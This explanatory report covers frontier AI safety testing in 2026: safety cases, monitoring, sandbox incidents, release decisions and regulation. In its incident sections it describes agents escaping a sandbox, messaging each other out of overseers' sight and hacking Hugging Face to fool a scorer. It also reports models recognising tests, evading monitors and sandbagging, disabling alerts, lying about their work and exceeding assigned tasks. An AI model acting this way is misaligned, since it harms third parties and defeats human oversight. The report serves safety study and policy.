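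A safety margin works when the evaluator knows roughly how large the error is. If a measurement could be too low by a factor of two, the developer can halve the threshold, though this will sometimes mean adding safeguards or delaying a release for a model that was safe. But a margin chosen for one error may be too small for another. If a model behaves safely whenever it recognises a test, a tenfold margin on its failure rate is enough when it recognises 90% of tests, but leaves a tenfold error when it recognises 99%. The developer can't tell how much margin is left when the measure stops working at high levels of ability, as METR's time horizon did when models became too capable for its tasks, and can't set a margin at all for a danger that has no test.

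Evaluators can avoid some of these problems by making an inability argument, which is that a model is safe because it couldn't cause the harm even if it tried, or even if a criminal had full control of it. If so, they don't need to know how the model behaves when nothing indicates that it is being monitored. The argument is convincing for weak models, since a model that can't write a working program won't take over a company's network even if it is inclined to.

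The evidence that a model can't cause a harm is that it failed to do so in tests, so the strength of that evidence depends on how hard the testers tried to make it succeed. The evidence is much stronger when the model fails at the early, easy steps towards the harm than when it fails only at the last one, since a better prompt or a larger budget might get it past a single step. Evaluators also have to consider what many copies of a model could do together. Testing one agent at a time would not have shown what OpenAI's swarm could do to Hugging Face.

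The argument that a model is safe because it lacks dangerous capabilities is becoming harder to make for the best models. It fails on hacking for GPT-6 Astra, which took over UK AISI's simulated company in every completed run. By 2025, several developers could no longer make the argument about biological weapons. It remains useful for smaller models and for harms that today's systems are far from being able to cause, but a developer has to make it again for every new model.

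### Safety cases

Once a model is capable of serious harm, its developer needs an argument for its safety that combines test results with other evidence. Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that safety-critical industries have long used such arguments, called safety cases. A safety case holds only for a given context, so one for using a model inside a sealed laboratory doesn't cover releasing it to the public.

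In September 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI proposed extending the idea to training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The proposed guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and incident investigation. Developers should penalise models for cheating during training, attack their own sandboxes to find gaps, and store agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them. They should also track whether models recognise tests and set levels of recognition at which they would not proceed, according to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* in The Indian Express.

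That last rule addresses the weakness in the statistics, because a developer that measures a high rate of test recognition could no longer take 3,000 clean runs at face value. *The Evaluation Differential* proposes something similar for auditors. Its protocol, TRACE, replaces a plain score with a restricted claim that accounts for whether the model recognised the test.

A safety case also answers Torchbearer's complaint about the burden of proof, because the developer has to argue that the model is safe instead of waiting for somebody to show that it isn't. But it can't be stronger than its evidence. Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI, which is meant to complement the company's safety cases, shows how the parts of such an argument can depend on one another. Mowshowitz quotes the four claims that Apollo will assess:

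1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developer's control.
2. Strong tests and deliberate attempts to provoke subversion do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. If a model reasoned about subversion, the reasoning would be detectable.

The four claims share a weakness, so they don't amount to four separate reasons for confidence. If the fourth is false, a model could have planned subversion without anyone noticing, and the clean results behind the second and third would be much weaker evidence. Only the first would still have much independent support, from the training records.

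OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity. Aircraft engineers can draw on decades of flights and on parts that fail in well-understood ways, but AI developers have nothing comparable for a model that behaves differently from the last one. The September guidelines also covered only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before release.

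The company still writes the argument and decides whether it is good enough, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board can oversee the decision. Every safety case also involves a value judgement. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) takes "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk, and testing cannot settle what risk other people should have to accept.

### Monitoring a model in use

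Monitoring has a great advantage over testing because it observes the model in real use. Recognising a test also doesn't help a model if someone is always checking. OpenAI now monitors all internal uses of frontier models that involve tools, as well as all its frontier reinforcement learning runs. It no longer trains these models with live access to the internet.

To test its new monitoring, OpenAI replayed tasks in which the long-running model had previously misbehaved. The new system caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged all the missed ones to be minor. One of these was a command that would have shut down every process the model had permission to stop, had it run. When OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face attack, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they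 broke into Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

Thirty hours would have been plenty of time to stop the attack. But the people who built the system already knew what that attack looked like, so the replay is weaker evidence about how it would handle a new one. A real incident on 20 September was a fairer test because the case was new. A model in training found a way through the network filters and contacted a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person responded three minutes later. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security incidents* reports that the automatic stop then failed, and the run continued for two and a half hours until engineers ended it by hand.

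Monitoring that detects no problems, like a test that finds none, may have missed them. OpenAI wrote on 20 July that it had not observed any serious circumvention of safeguards since restoring access to its long-running model several weeks earlier. That month, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI later found that the models responsible had been leaving each other messages since May. The attack doesn't contradict OpenAI's statement, because the statement was about internal use and the attack began in a hacking test, but OpenAI could be confident only about what its monitoring covered.

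Monitoring is also difficult at scale. If a model fails 1,000 times in a million daily uses, a monitor that catches 99% of failures and wrongly flags one harmless use in 1,000 would miss 10 failures a day and raise nearly 2,000 alerts, about half of them false. People would have to sort through these alerts quickly enough to intervene. A large company could manage this if most failures are slow or reversible. Monitoring helps much less when a user has already copied down dangerous instructions, and not at all when people run a downloaded model on their own computers.

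Much of today's monitoring relies on reading a model's written reasoning. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has said that this may become less effective as advanced models do more of their computation without writing it out, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, states that models have already become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. The company now wants the industry's first shared threshold to depend on whether developers can still monitor their models. If they can't, they would lose monitoring as a safeguard while their tests were also becoming less reliable because models recognise them.

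### Looking inside the model

A model's words and actions may mislead, so researchers can also study the computations that produce them. OpenAI's monitoring starts with detectors that examine these computations, and other models then read the model's reasoning and actions.

The most direct way to check a clean test result is to suppress the model's awareness that it is being evaluated and repeat the test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that when Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model misbehaved more in some cases. An evaluator who saw only the ordinary result would have thought the model safer than it was. An unchanged result would have been some reason to trust the original test, though the suppression might have failed.

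Studying a model's internals could therefore make a test more likely to catch a danger, but it can't show that there is none while the detectors' error rates are unknown. To measure those rates, researchers can build a "model organism", a model they deliberately give the property they want to study. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* uses a marker to label each instance of awareness, because a model's awareness of being tested varies from prompt to prompt. But a detector that finds deliberately planted awareness may still miss awareness that arose on its own during training.

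## Can safety testing itself cause harm?

Yes, and it did so several times in 2026. To find out how much damage a very capable model could do as a hacker, evaluators switch off the safeguards that would stop it, give it working tools and tell it to break into something. If the test environment is not fully isolated, the same conditions can lead to a real attack.

OpenAI later measured the effect of the missing safeguards by running hacking challenges with the public ChatGPT's instructions and harness. These could reduce a model's tendency to compromise the surrounding infrastructure more than a hundredfold, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Leaving these protections on would make testing much safer, but the test would no longer show what a criminal who got past them could do.

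### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack arose from a test using ExploitGym, the set of hacking challenges that OpenAI also used for its honeypot test. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never meant to release. It gave the agents no internet access and intended each to work alone. But the agents could reach an internal server that supplied the software packages they needed, and that server was connected to the internet.

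The trouble began during training on 12 May, when an agent that lacked a file left a note on the server asking other agents for it. By late May agents were using the server as a message board and had found a way onto the internet, and an OpenAI team had seen signs of both. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the board. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) records that the on-call staff advised that the run didn't have to be stopped. A week later the agents' activity crashed the server. OpenAI rebuilt it, inadvertently erasing the board, and resumed testing on 7 July, when the leaders handling the incident still didn't know how much the agents had been communicating.

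On 8 July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, and one that was stuck on its task started a new board. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) count about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there by 13 July. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which began after an agent found login credentials that the company's users had left exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Some agents refused to take part, and one called the attack "clearly unethical". But of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack gathered pace, more than 90% took part.

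Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI had noticed its own part in it. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, when the agents were taking control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. The programmer Simon Willison notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked for the exposed credentials to be revoked and was told they already had been. OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

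Wijk and colleagues, two of whom work at METR, read the agents' messages and reasoning and believe that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Fortune (2026) had reported in July that the agents were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test. But within hours of starting the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden text for any task without solving it. They had also read the published paper on ExploitGym, and they believed that the scorer would check whether they had found the text by the intended route. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing.

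If this account is right, hiding the answers better would not have prevented the attack. Removing impossible tasks might have done more to prevent it. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Many of those 198 tasks had no solution, and the agents rarely gave up.

### Accidents in other tests

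Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began searching its own records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs, out of 141,006, in which Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. These were Anthropic's own evaluations, run in an environment built by Irregular. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. Claude Opus 4.7 got into the database of a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, and continued after recognising that the company was real.

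Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, which sounds negligible. But evaluators repeat these tests so often that another 50,000 runs under the same conditions would have had nearly a 90% chance of producing another breach, if the runs were independent. (They weren't quite, since four of the six attacked the same company.)

Nobody at Anthropic noticed the breaches when they happened. In a letter to the company, US Representative Casar's office (2026) complained that the earliest had gone undetected for roughly three months. The true delay was longer, because in August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, after its earlier search had missed some transcripts. This incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

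Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models repeatedly wrote that they were in a simulation. It was also reassured that its newest model had stopped once it identified its target as real. Anthropic (2026) later reran parts of the transcripts with changes. Mythos 5 kept attacking when given stronger evidence that it was on the real internet, and stopped only when that evidence was unambiguous. The newest model usually continued its attack in the reruns, so its earlier decision to stop may have been luck. Anthropic now blames biased reasoning and recklessness as well as the open connection.

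OpenAI (2026) reports a similar accident in a test run by Irregular, in which one of OpenAI's models exploited a real website whose address matched the name of a fictional target. Irregular has disclosed related incidents with other developers' models, and it was also involved in cases at Meta and Google. When several developers use the same contractor, its mistakes can affect all of them, which is another drawback of having so few evaluators.

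UK AISI's accident had a different origin, because the institute had deliberately left internet access on so that agents could download tools as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions in the 10 affected runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took 2, in 1 of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 invented people to vouch for malicious code it was trying to get into a public software project, but a human maintainer rejected the code. Some runs had faulty instructions that made the task seem impossible within the rules, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed. According to OpenAI, Sol also reused a login token that another company's agent had left in public during a separate test.

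| Models | Who ran the test | How they reached the internet | Known extent |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's, in the Hugging Face attack | OpenAI | Broke out of a sandbox | About 700 agents |
| Anthropic's | Anthropic, in Irregular's environment | Connection left open by mistake | 7 runs, 4 incidents |
| OpenAI's, at Irregular | Irregular | Connection left open by mistake | One real website |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's, at UK AISI | UK AISI | Connection left on deliberately | 19 actions in 10 of 122 runs |

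Tests run by outsiders were therefore no safer than those run by developers. Giving up testing wouldn't have removed the danger, because OpenAI's agents first got onto the internet during training.

### What can leak out of a test

A test can also do harm by leaking sensitive material. The worst leak would be of the model's weights, because the developer couldn't undo it. None of the 2026 accidents is known to have involved stolen weights, but every outside evaluator with deep access adds another way they could be stolen.

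Publishing what went wrong in a safety test helps other evaluators, but it could also help attackers. Anthropic released a lightly redacted transcript of Mythos 5's attack so that others could study it. The risk from that release is modest because the model used basic techniques. OpenAI's agents had found previously unknown flaws in commercial software, so OpenAI told the manufacturer privately before describing them publicly. Details of the tests can be misused too. The agents on the message board used ExploitGym's public code to learn how to fake answers.

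Leaked test questions cause harm more slowly, by contaminating the training data of later models. During the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol agents copied private evaluation data into a public dataset, where anyone collecting training data could have picked it up. Test developers can guard against this by holding questions in reserve and rotating them, as the group MLCommons does with its safety tests, but they will eventually run out of unused questions.

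### Making tests safer, and what it costs

The obvious remedy is to run tests without internet access. Under the rules in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), outside organisations that test its unreleased models for hacking should work offline by default and check the sandbox before every evaluation. They should also have the model try to escape first, under close supervision and preferably inside a second sandbox. Working offline makes tests less realistic, because real attackers use the internet, and a model that fails offline might succeed if it could download one more tool. UK AISI hopes to keep some realism by allowing only selected connections, and now requires a justification for granting internet access.

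Isolation can also fail. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, but the agents escaped through previously unknown flaws. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

Evaluators can go further and simulate everything, so that nothing the model does has real effects. Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident this way. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30%, but the newer models did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. The simulation made the test safe, but it also makes it hard to infer from the 30% how the newer models would behave on real networks.

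Anthropic also wants prompts to state what is off limits, as an instruction ("You should not access the internet") rather than a claim about the environment that may turn out to be false. Stating the limits does little harm in a capability evaluation, but it can prevent a behaviour evaluation from measuring what the model does when nobody has spelled them out.

Another of its rules is to confirm that each task has a solution. That removes one cause of desperate behaviour, but it also excludes tasks that nobody has solved yet. Those are the hardest tasks, and evaluators need very hard tasks to find the limits of the best models. OpenAI is instead training models to recognise a broken task and stop, by rewarding them when they do. If that works, evaluators could keep some unsolved tasks.

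Live monitoring preserves more of a test's realism. Anthropic now uses a classifier that blocks attempts to escape, ends the task and alerts a person. At OpenAI, staff who receive the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. But a monitor that stops too many runs will make a model look weaker than it is, and one that reads the model's reasoning can be misled. Anthropic tried a new monitor of that kind on the Mythos 5 transcript. It too accepted the model's insistence that everything was simulated and raised no alarm, but the live blocking monitors did catch the behaviour.

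Protecting the developer's secrets tends to cost independence. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report from the British defence think tank RUSI, offer an Access–Risk Matrix for deciding how much protection an evaluation needs. It sets six types of access, from simply querying a model to seeing its internals or training data, against seven risks:

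- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities
- manipulation of the model
- bypassing of its safeguards
- accidental exposure
- compromised credentials
- access that persists after it should have ended

Each combination gets a severity rating, and the report suggests controls for each risk, to be applied by the developer, the evaluator or both. A developer can then add protection where the risk is high instead of refusing access. The ratings are indicative and come from workshops and consultations with 39 experts, not from records of how often each problem occurs. Google supported the project. The matrix dates from May 2026, before the summer's accidents. Its categories mostly concern what people might do to a model or take from its developer, so they are less useful for a model that attacks third parties.

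Under the report's principles, evaluators should get only the access they need, for a limited time. In practice this leads to staged access, where an evaluator starts with limited access and gets more as the work requires. The evaluator then has to justify each step to the company being evaluated, and may never ask for the record that would have revealed an unexpected problem. Anthropic's rule on internet access works similarly. An outside tester who needs a connection has to settle with Anthropic whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that goes out of bounds.

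Confidential computation, the method behind AVERI's sealed test of a Google model, protects both sides' secrets. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used it for a second evaluation with its own private questions. But the secrecy limited what the public could learn. AVERI gave Google a confidential report, and no score for the model was published, as MINT Research notes. The method also suits lists of questions better than hacking tests. It keeps the questions secret by blocking hidden code from reaching the network, but a hacking agent needs tools and something to attack.

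Stopping testing is the remedy with the greatest drawbacks. Anthropic halted all its cyber evaluations on 23 July and had resumed them by the end of August, with external evaluations paused longer than internal ones. (OpenAI also paused some training.) Until the external tests resumed, only Anthropic could test its unreleased models for hacking ability, and it then wrote the conditions under which outsiders could return. The conditions are sensible, but evaluators would be more independent if the company whose models they test didn't set them. OpenAI said in August that it would bring together national AI institutes, independent evaluators and other developers to work on shared practices.

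## What has to happen when an evaluation finds danger?

In the United States, no federal law requires a developer to hold back a model that an evaluation finds dangerous. The developer decides what to do under its own safety framework, which it can rewrite. A few states have added duties, mostly to publish and report. The European Union can have a dangerous model withdrawn.

### How a safety framework works

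A safety framework commits a developer to adding safeguards before it releases a model that crosses one of the framework's thresholds. The developer can still release the model once those safeguards are in place.

For hacking, the highest level in OpenAI's framework is "Critical". According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches it by meeting either of two conditions:

1. It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, without human help.
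2. It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

OpenAI then has to guard against criminals who misuse the model and against the model attacking something on its own. The second danger exists before the model has any customers, so a Critical model needs stronger safeguards during development as well as before release.

OpenAI may release the model once it believes that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. This part of the rule is much vaguer than the threshold. Two experts could probably agree on whether a model had broken into a hardened browser, but they might disagree about whether the remaining risk was small enough, and OpenAI makes that judgement itself.

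Outside evaluators are not guaranteed a role in the decision. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise outside evaluation "as appropriate", and OpenAI promises it "when available and feasible".

### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's framework had its hardest test in August 2026. On 7 August the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, a model it was still developing.

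Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. It might have learned about those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, that had only recently become public. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account. On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level, and released it two days later.

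OpenAI had delayed parts of the work in the meantime. After the Hugging Face attack it paused some of its frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's. It held back larger reinforcement learning runs for longer and restarted the biggest on 28 August, under new security requirements. (It also deactivated the unreleased research model that had taken part in the attack, as Fortune (2026) reported.)

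OpenAI released Astra with its most advanced hacking abilities limited to a small group of testers, with wider access to follow for people who defend computer systems. For everyone else, the model refuses more requests, and a monitoring system can stop it in the middle of a task. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the monitoring may mistakenly interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

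Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI relies on classifiers and monitoring to catch the other 8.5%, but its *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that monitoring has become harder. When OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform on tests without being detected, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI responds that it had asked for evasion in these tests, and that Astra breaks security rules less often than Sol does.

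OpenAI also knew that Astra had misbehaved in 12% of UK AISI's simulated runs. Those runs did not include the cyber classifiers, so OpenAI could argue that the released product was safer. But it still released Astra after a worrying finding from a government evaluator.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

Less than four weeks later, on 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, as planned. It had intended to release the model in October and build it into ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

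GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor in alignment tests. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that it was more deceptive, sometimes gave false accounts of what it had done, and tended to go beyond its assigned task without checking back. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that it had also improved, becoming less likely to get "lazy" when a task got difficult. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between safety and other goals. An agent that persists with difficult tasks is more useful, but it may also continue when it should stop and ask.

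OpenAI released the model it had placed at its highest level of danger, but withheld its successor because of how the successor behaved. These decisions can be consistent. A very capable model may be acceptable if it reliably stays within its limits, and a model that is good at hacking but somewhat better behaved may be safer than a slightly weaker one that lies about what it has done. But shelving a release doesn't by itself stop a developer from using the model internally, where a tendency to exceed its authority can also do harm. It also doesn't stop the developer from building later models in the same line, and UK AISI has already tested a newer one, GPT-6.2 Astra.

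OpenAI had already begun a broader pause after a model in training reached a public chatbot on 20 September. It stopped other training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models until it had added precautions. Mint notes that the model involved was not GPT-6.1 Astra.

These decisions are good evidence that test results can stop a product launch, but weaker evidence that the system works, because OpenAI ran the tests, set the standard and made the decisions. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits the company for its restraint but argues that a private company should not be responsible for deciding whether to release a potentially dangerous product.

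### Anthropic's weaker promise to pause

Developers can also change the promise. Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors were doing. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

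The change is easy to defend for a single company. If Anthropic stopped and an equally capable but less careful rival continued, the world might be no safer, and Anthropic would have lost its influence over the technology. But suppose two companies reason this way, are level with each other, and both have models they can't make safe. Neither pauses because neither has a lead, although each might have been glad to stop if the other had. This kind of promise is therefore weakest in a close race, when developers are also most tempted to cut corners.

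Anthropic has still paused work since then, including its cyber evaluations in July. But a voluntary pause is less useful to others because they can't count on it.

### What the law requires

The table compares the main laws on frontier models in Europe and the United States, along with two California bills as introduced in 2025. A dash marks an unconfirmed detail.

| | Who is covered | Who evaluates | What becomes public | Can a finding stop a release? | Maximum penalty | Start |
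|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | The developer; the European Commission can also evaluate a model or appoint experts | A summary of the training data | Yes, the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 |
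| EU Code of Practice | Developers that sign it | The developer and independent outsiders, with exceptions | Summaries of frameworks and model reports, where necessary | Signatories promise not to proceed if the risk is unacceptable | None of its own | August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Developers using over 10²⁶ training operations; the main duties apply above $500 million in revenue | The developer, which must describe its use of outsiders | Safety framework, and a report with each new model | No | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
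| New York RAISE Act | Much as in SB 53 | Much as in SB 53 | Much as in SB 53 | No | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | The developer; an independent auditor checks compliance every year | Safety framework | Not through the audit | — | — |
| California SB 813 (bill) | Developers that seek certification | Private bodies approved by the state | — | No, certification is optional | — | Proposed in 2025 |
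| California AB 1405 (bill) | AI auditors | Auditors on a state register | The register | No | — | Proposed in 2025 |

Europe has the strongest power on paper. If the European Commission has a serious and well-founded concern that a model poses a systemic risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk or take the model off the market.

Developers can voluntarily follow the Code of Practice to show that they are meeting the Act's requirements. Appendix 3.5 commits them to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". A developer is exempt if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it searched early for evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and still couldn't appoint anyone qualified. In the second case, it has to count the missing evaluation as an added uncertainty when it judges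 the risk. This exception could become important because so few evaluators are available.

SB 53 is more modest, but it turns some voluntary promises into legal duties. A large developer has to publish a safety framework and follow it. The company writes the framework itself and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law would therefore hold Anthropic to its new policy on pausing, but it doesn't prevent the company from adopting a weaker one.

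New York nearly adopted a stricter rule. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have prohibited a developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it only with amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the act close to California's law.

Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits of frontier developers, according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026). Under Section 10(d) of SB 315, the auditor checks "compliance with the requirements of this Section". Such an audit is useful when a developer breaks its own framework, but it is of little help when the framework is too weak, because an auditor could find full compliance without judging whether the framework was any good.

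The two bills concern evaluators more than developers. SB 813 would let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, much as Andrew Freedman of Fathom proposes. Developers would have a strong reason to seek certification, because it would give them a defence if someone sued over harm the model had caused. AB 1405 would have AI auditors enrol on a public register and give people a way to report misconduct by auditors.

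### Voluntary rules and a stalled bill in Washington

Federal policy has so far relied on cooperation. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directs agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The National Security Agency will use the results to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*. David Sacks welcomed the change because companies could comply without delaying their releases.

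If the agency found something alarming on the twentieth day, it would have no power under the order to delay the release. The order explicitly rules out any mandatory licensing or clearance, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). Confidentiality rules also cover the testing, so the public might not hear about the finding. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by late July the White House had sent developers draft standards for comment but had not published them.

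The government has some power over individual models. Around the beginning of July, the administration lifted export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after a standoff with the company. But export controls restrict who abroad may have a technology, so they are poorly suited to dealing with a model that is unsafe at home.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed in September. Its six signatories promise to identify and fix safety problems. *美中AI安全沟通渠道须具备什么要素*, an opinion piece by 李 and 赫德林 on communication between the United States and China, points out that the accord doesn't require them to notify regulators and sets no deadline for reporting. The administration's new Super Intelligence Force is designing a system for reporting incidents to the government, but it isn't a regulator, and somebody else would have to make its recommendations binding.

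A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would do more. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July. It would require developers to plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to review by independent verification organisations (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The larger draft it came from would also have overridden, for three years, state laws on how companies build AI models. After the Hugging Face attack, Representative Suhas Subramanyam sought to add rules on containing models during tests (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

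Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote in December. But Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and Trahan began rewriting the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would override only less strict state laws and would require audits of recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December, and Trahan may go ahead without him. In the Senate, talks on a bipartisan safety bill had already stalled in September, as Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

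The new majorities take office in January, but Trump can still veto what they pass. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports support in both parties for mandatory frameworks but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain. Some proposals go well beyond the FRONTIER Act. Senator Mark Warner's bill would set up testing before deployment, and Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran want developers to be able to shut down the most powerful systems.

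### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

While Congress was debating new rules, California Attorney General Rob Bonta used existing law to sue OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, Bonta claims that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading people about how safely it develops and tests its models. He also claims that its testing is a public nuisance because the possible harm to businesses, institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of testing unsafely.

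Neither claim depends on a law written for AI. That may be because SB 53 has little to say about an attack like this one. Under SB 53, loss of control over a model is a critical safety incident if it kills or injures someone, and nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. (The law also covers models that deceive their developer to escape its controls, but only where this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.)

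California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for every violation it proves. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the fine would be $200,000 per defendant, which is trivial for OpenAI. But a court could count violations very differently, for instance by the number of people a statement misled. The more serious threat is an order to change how OpenAI tests its models, or to give up profits from the alleged misconduct.

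OpenAI says the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI developer has found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The company points to the reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened. No court has ruled on the claims yet.

Much of the evidence in California's lawsuit against OpenAI comes from the company itself. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that its internal agents could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and its later research showing that more capable models are harder to supervise. Using such disclosures in court gives findings consequences, but it could also lead companies to publish less. A legal duty to report incidents would reduce this problem, since companies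 would break the law by staying silent.

### Does evaluation without consequences do more harm than good?

In *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, Gabriel Alfour, an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI, argues that outside evaluations help only if a law forces companies to act on the results. Apollo Research has published an account of how its work would reduce risk. Its first two assumptions are that regulations require independent audits and that they require action after a worrying result. Alfour replies that no such regulation exists. He knew of no model that anyone had blocked, delayed or restricted because of an outside evaluation.

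Nor does he regard the existing work as harmless. It takes money and talented people away from campaigning for laws, and it gives the public the impression that somebody is keeping the companies in check. Alfour quotes the head of METR as saying that she wouldn't describe METR's work up to then as "meaningful oversight", partly because confidentiality agreements kept it from raising the alarm. (METR now has better publication rights at Anthropic.)

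His critics are right that some regulations exist. The EU's rules come close to meeting both of Apollo's assumptions, at least for companies that sign the Code. The first assumption now holds in Illinois, but the second mostly doesn't hold anywhere in the United States.

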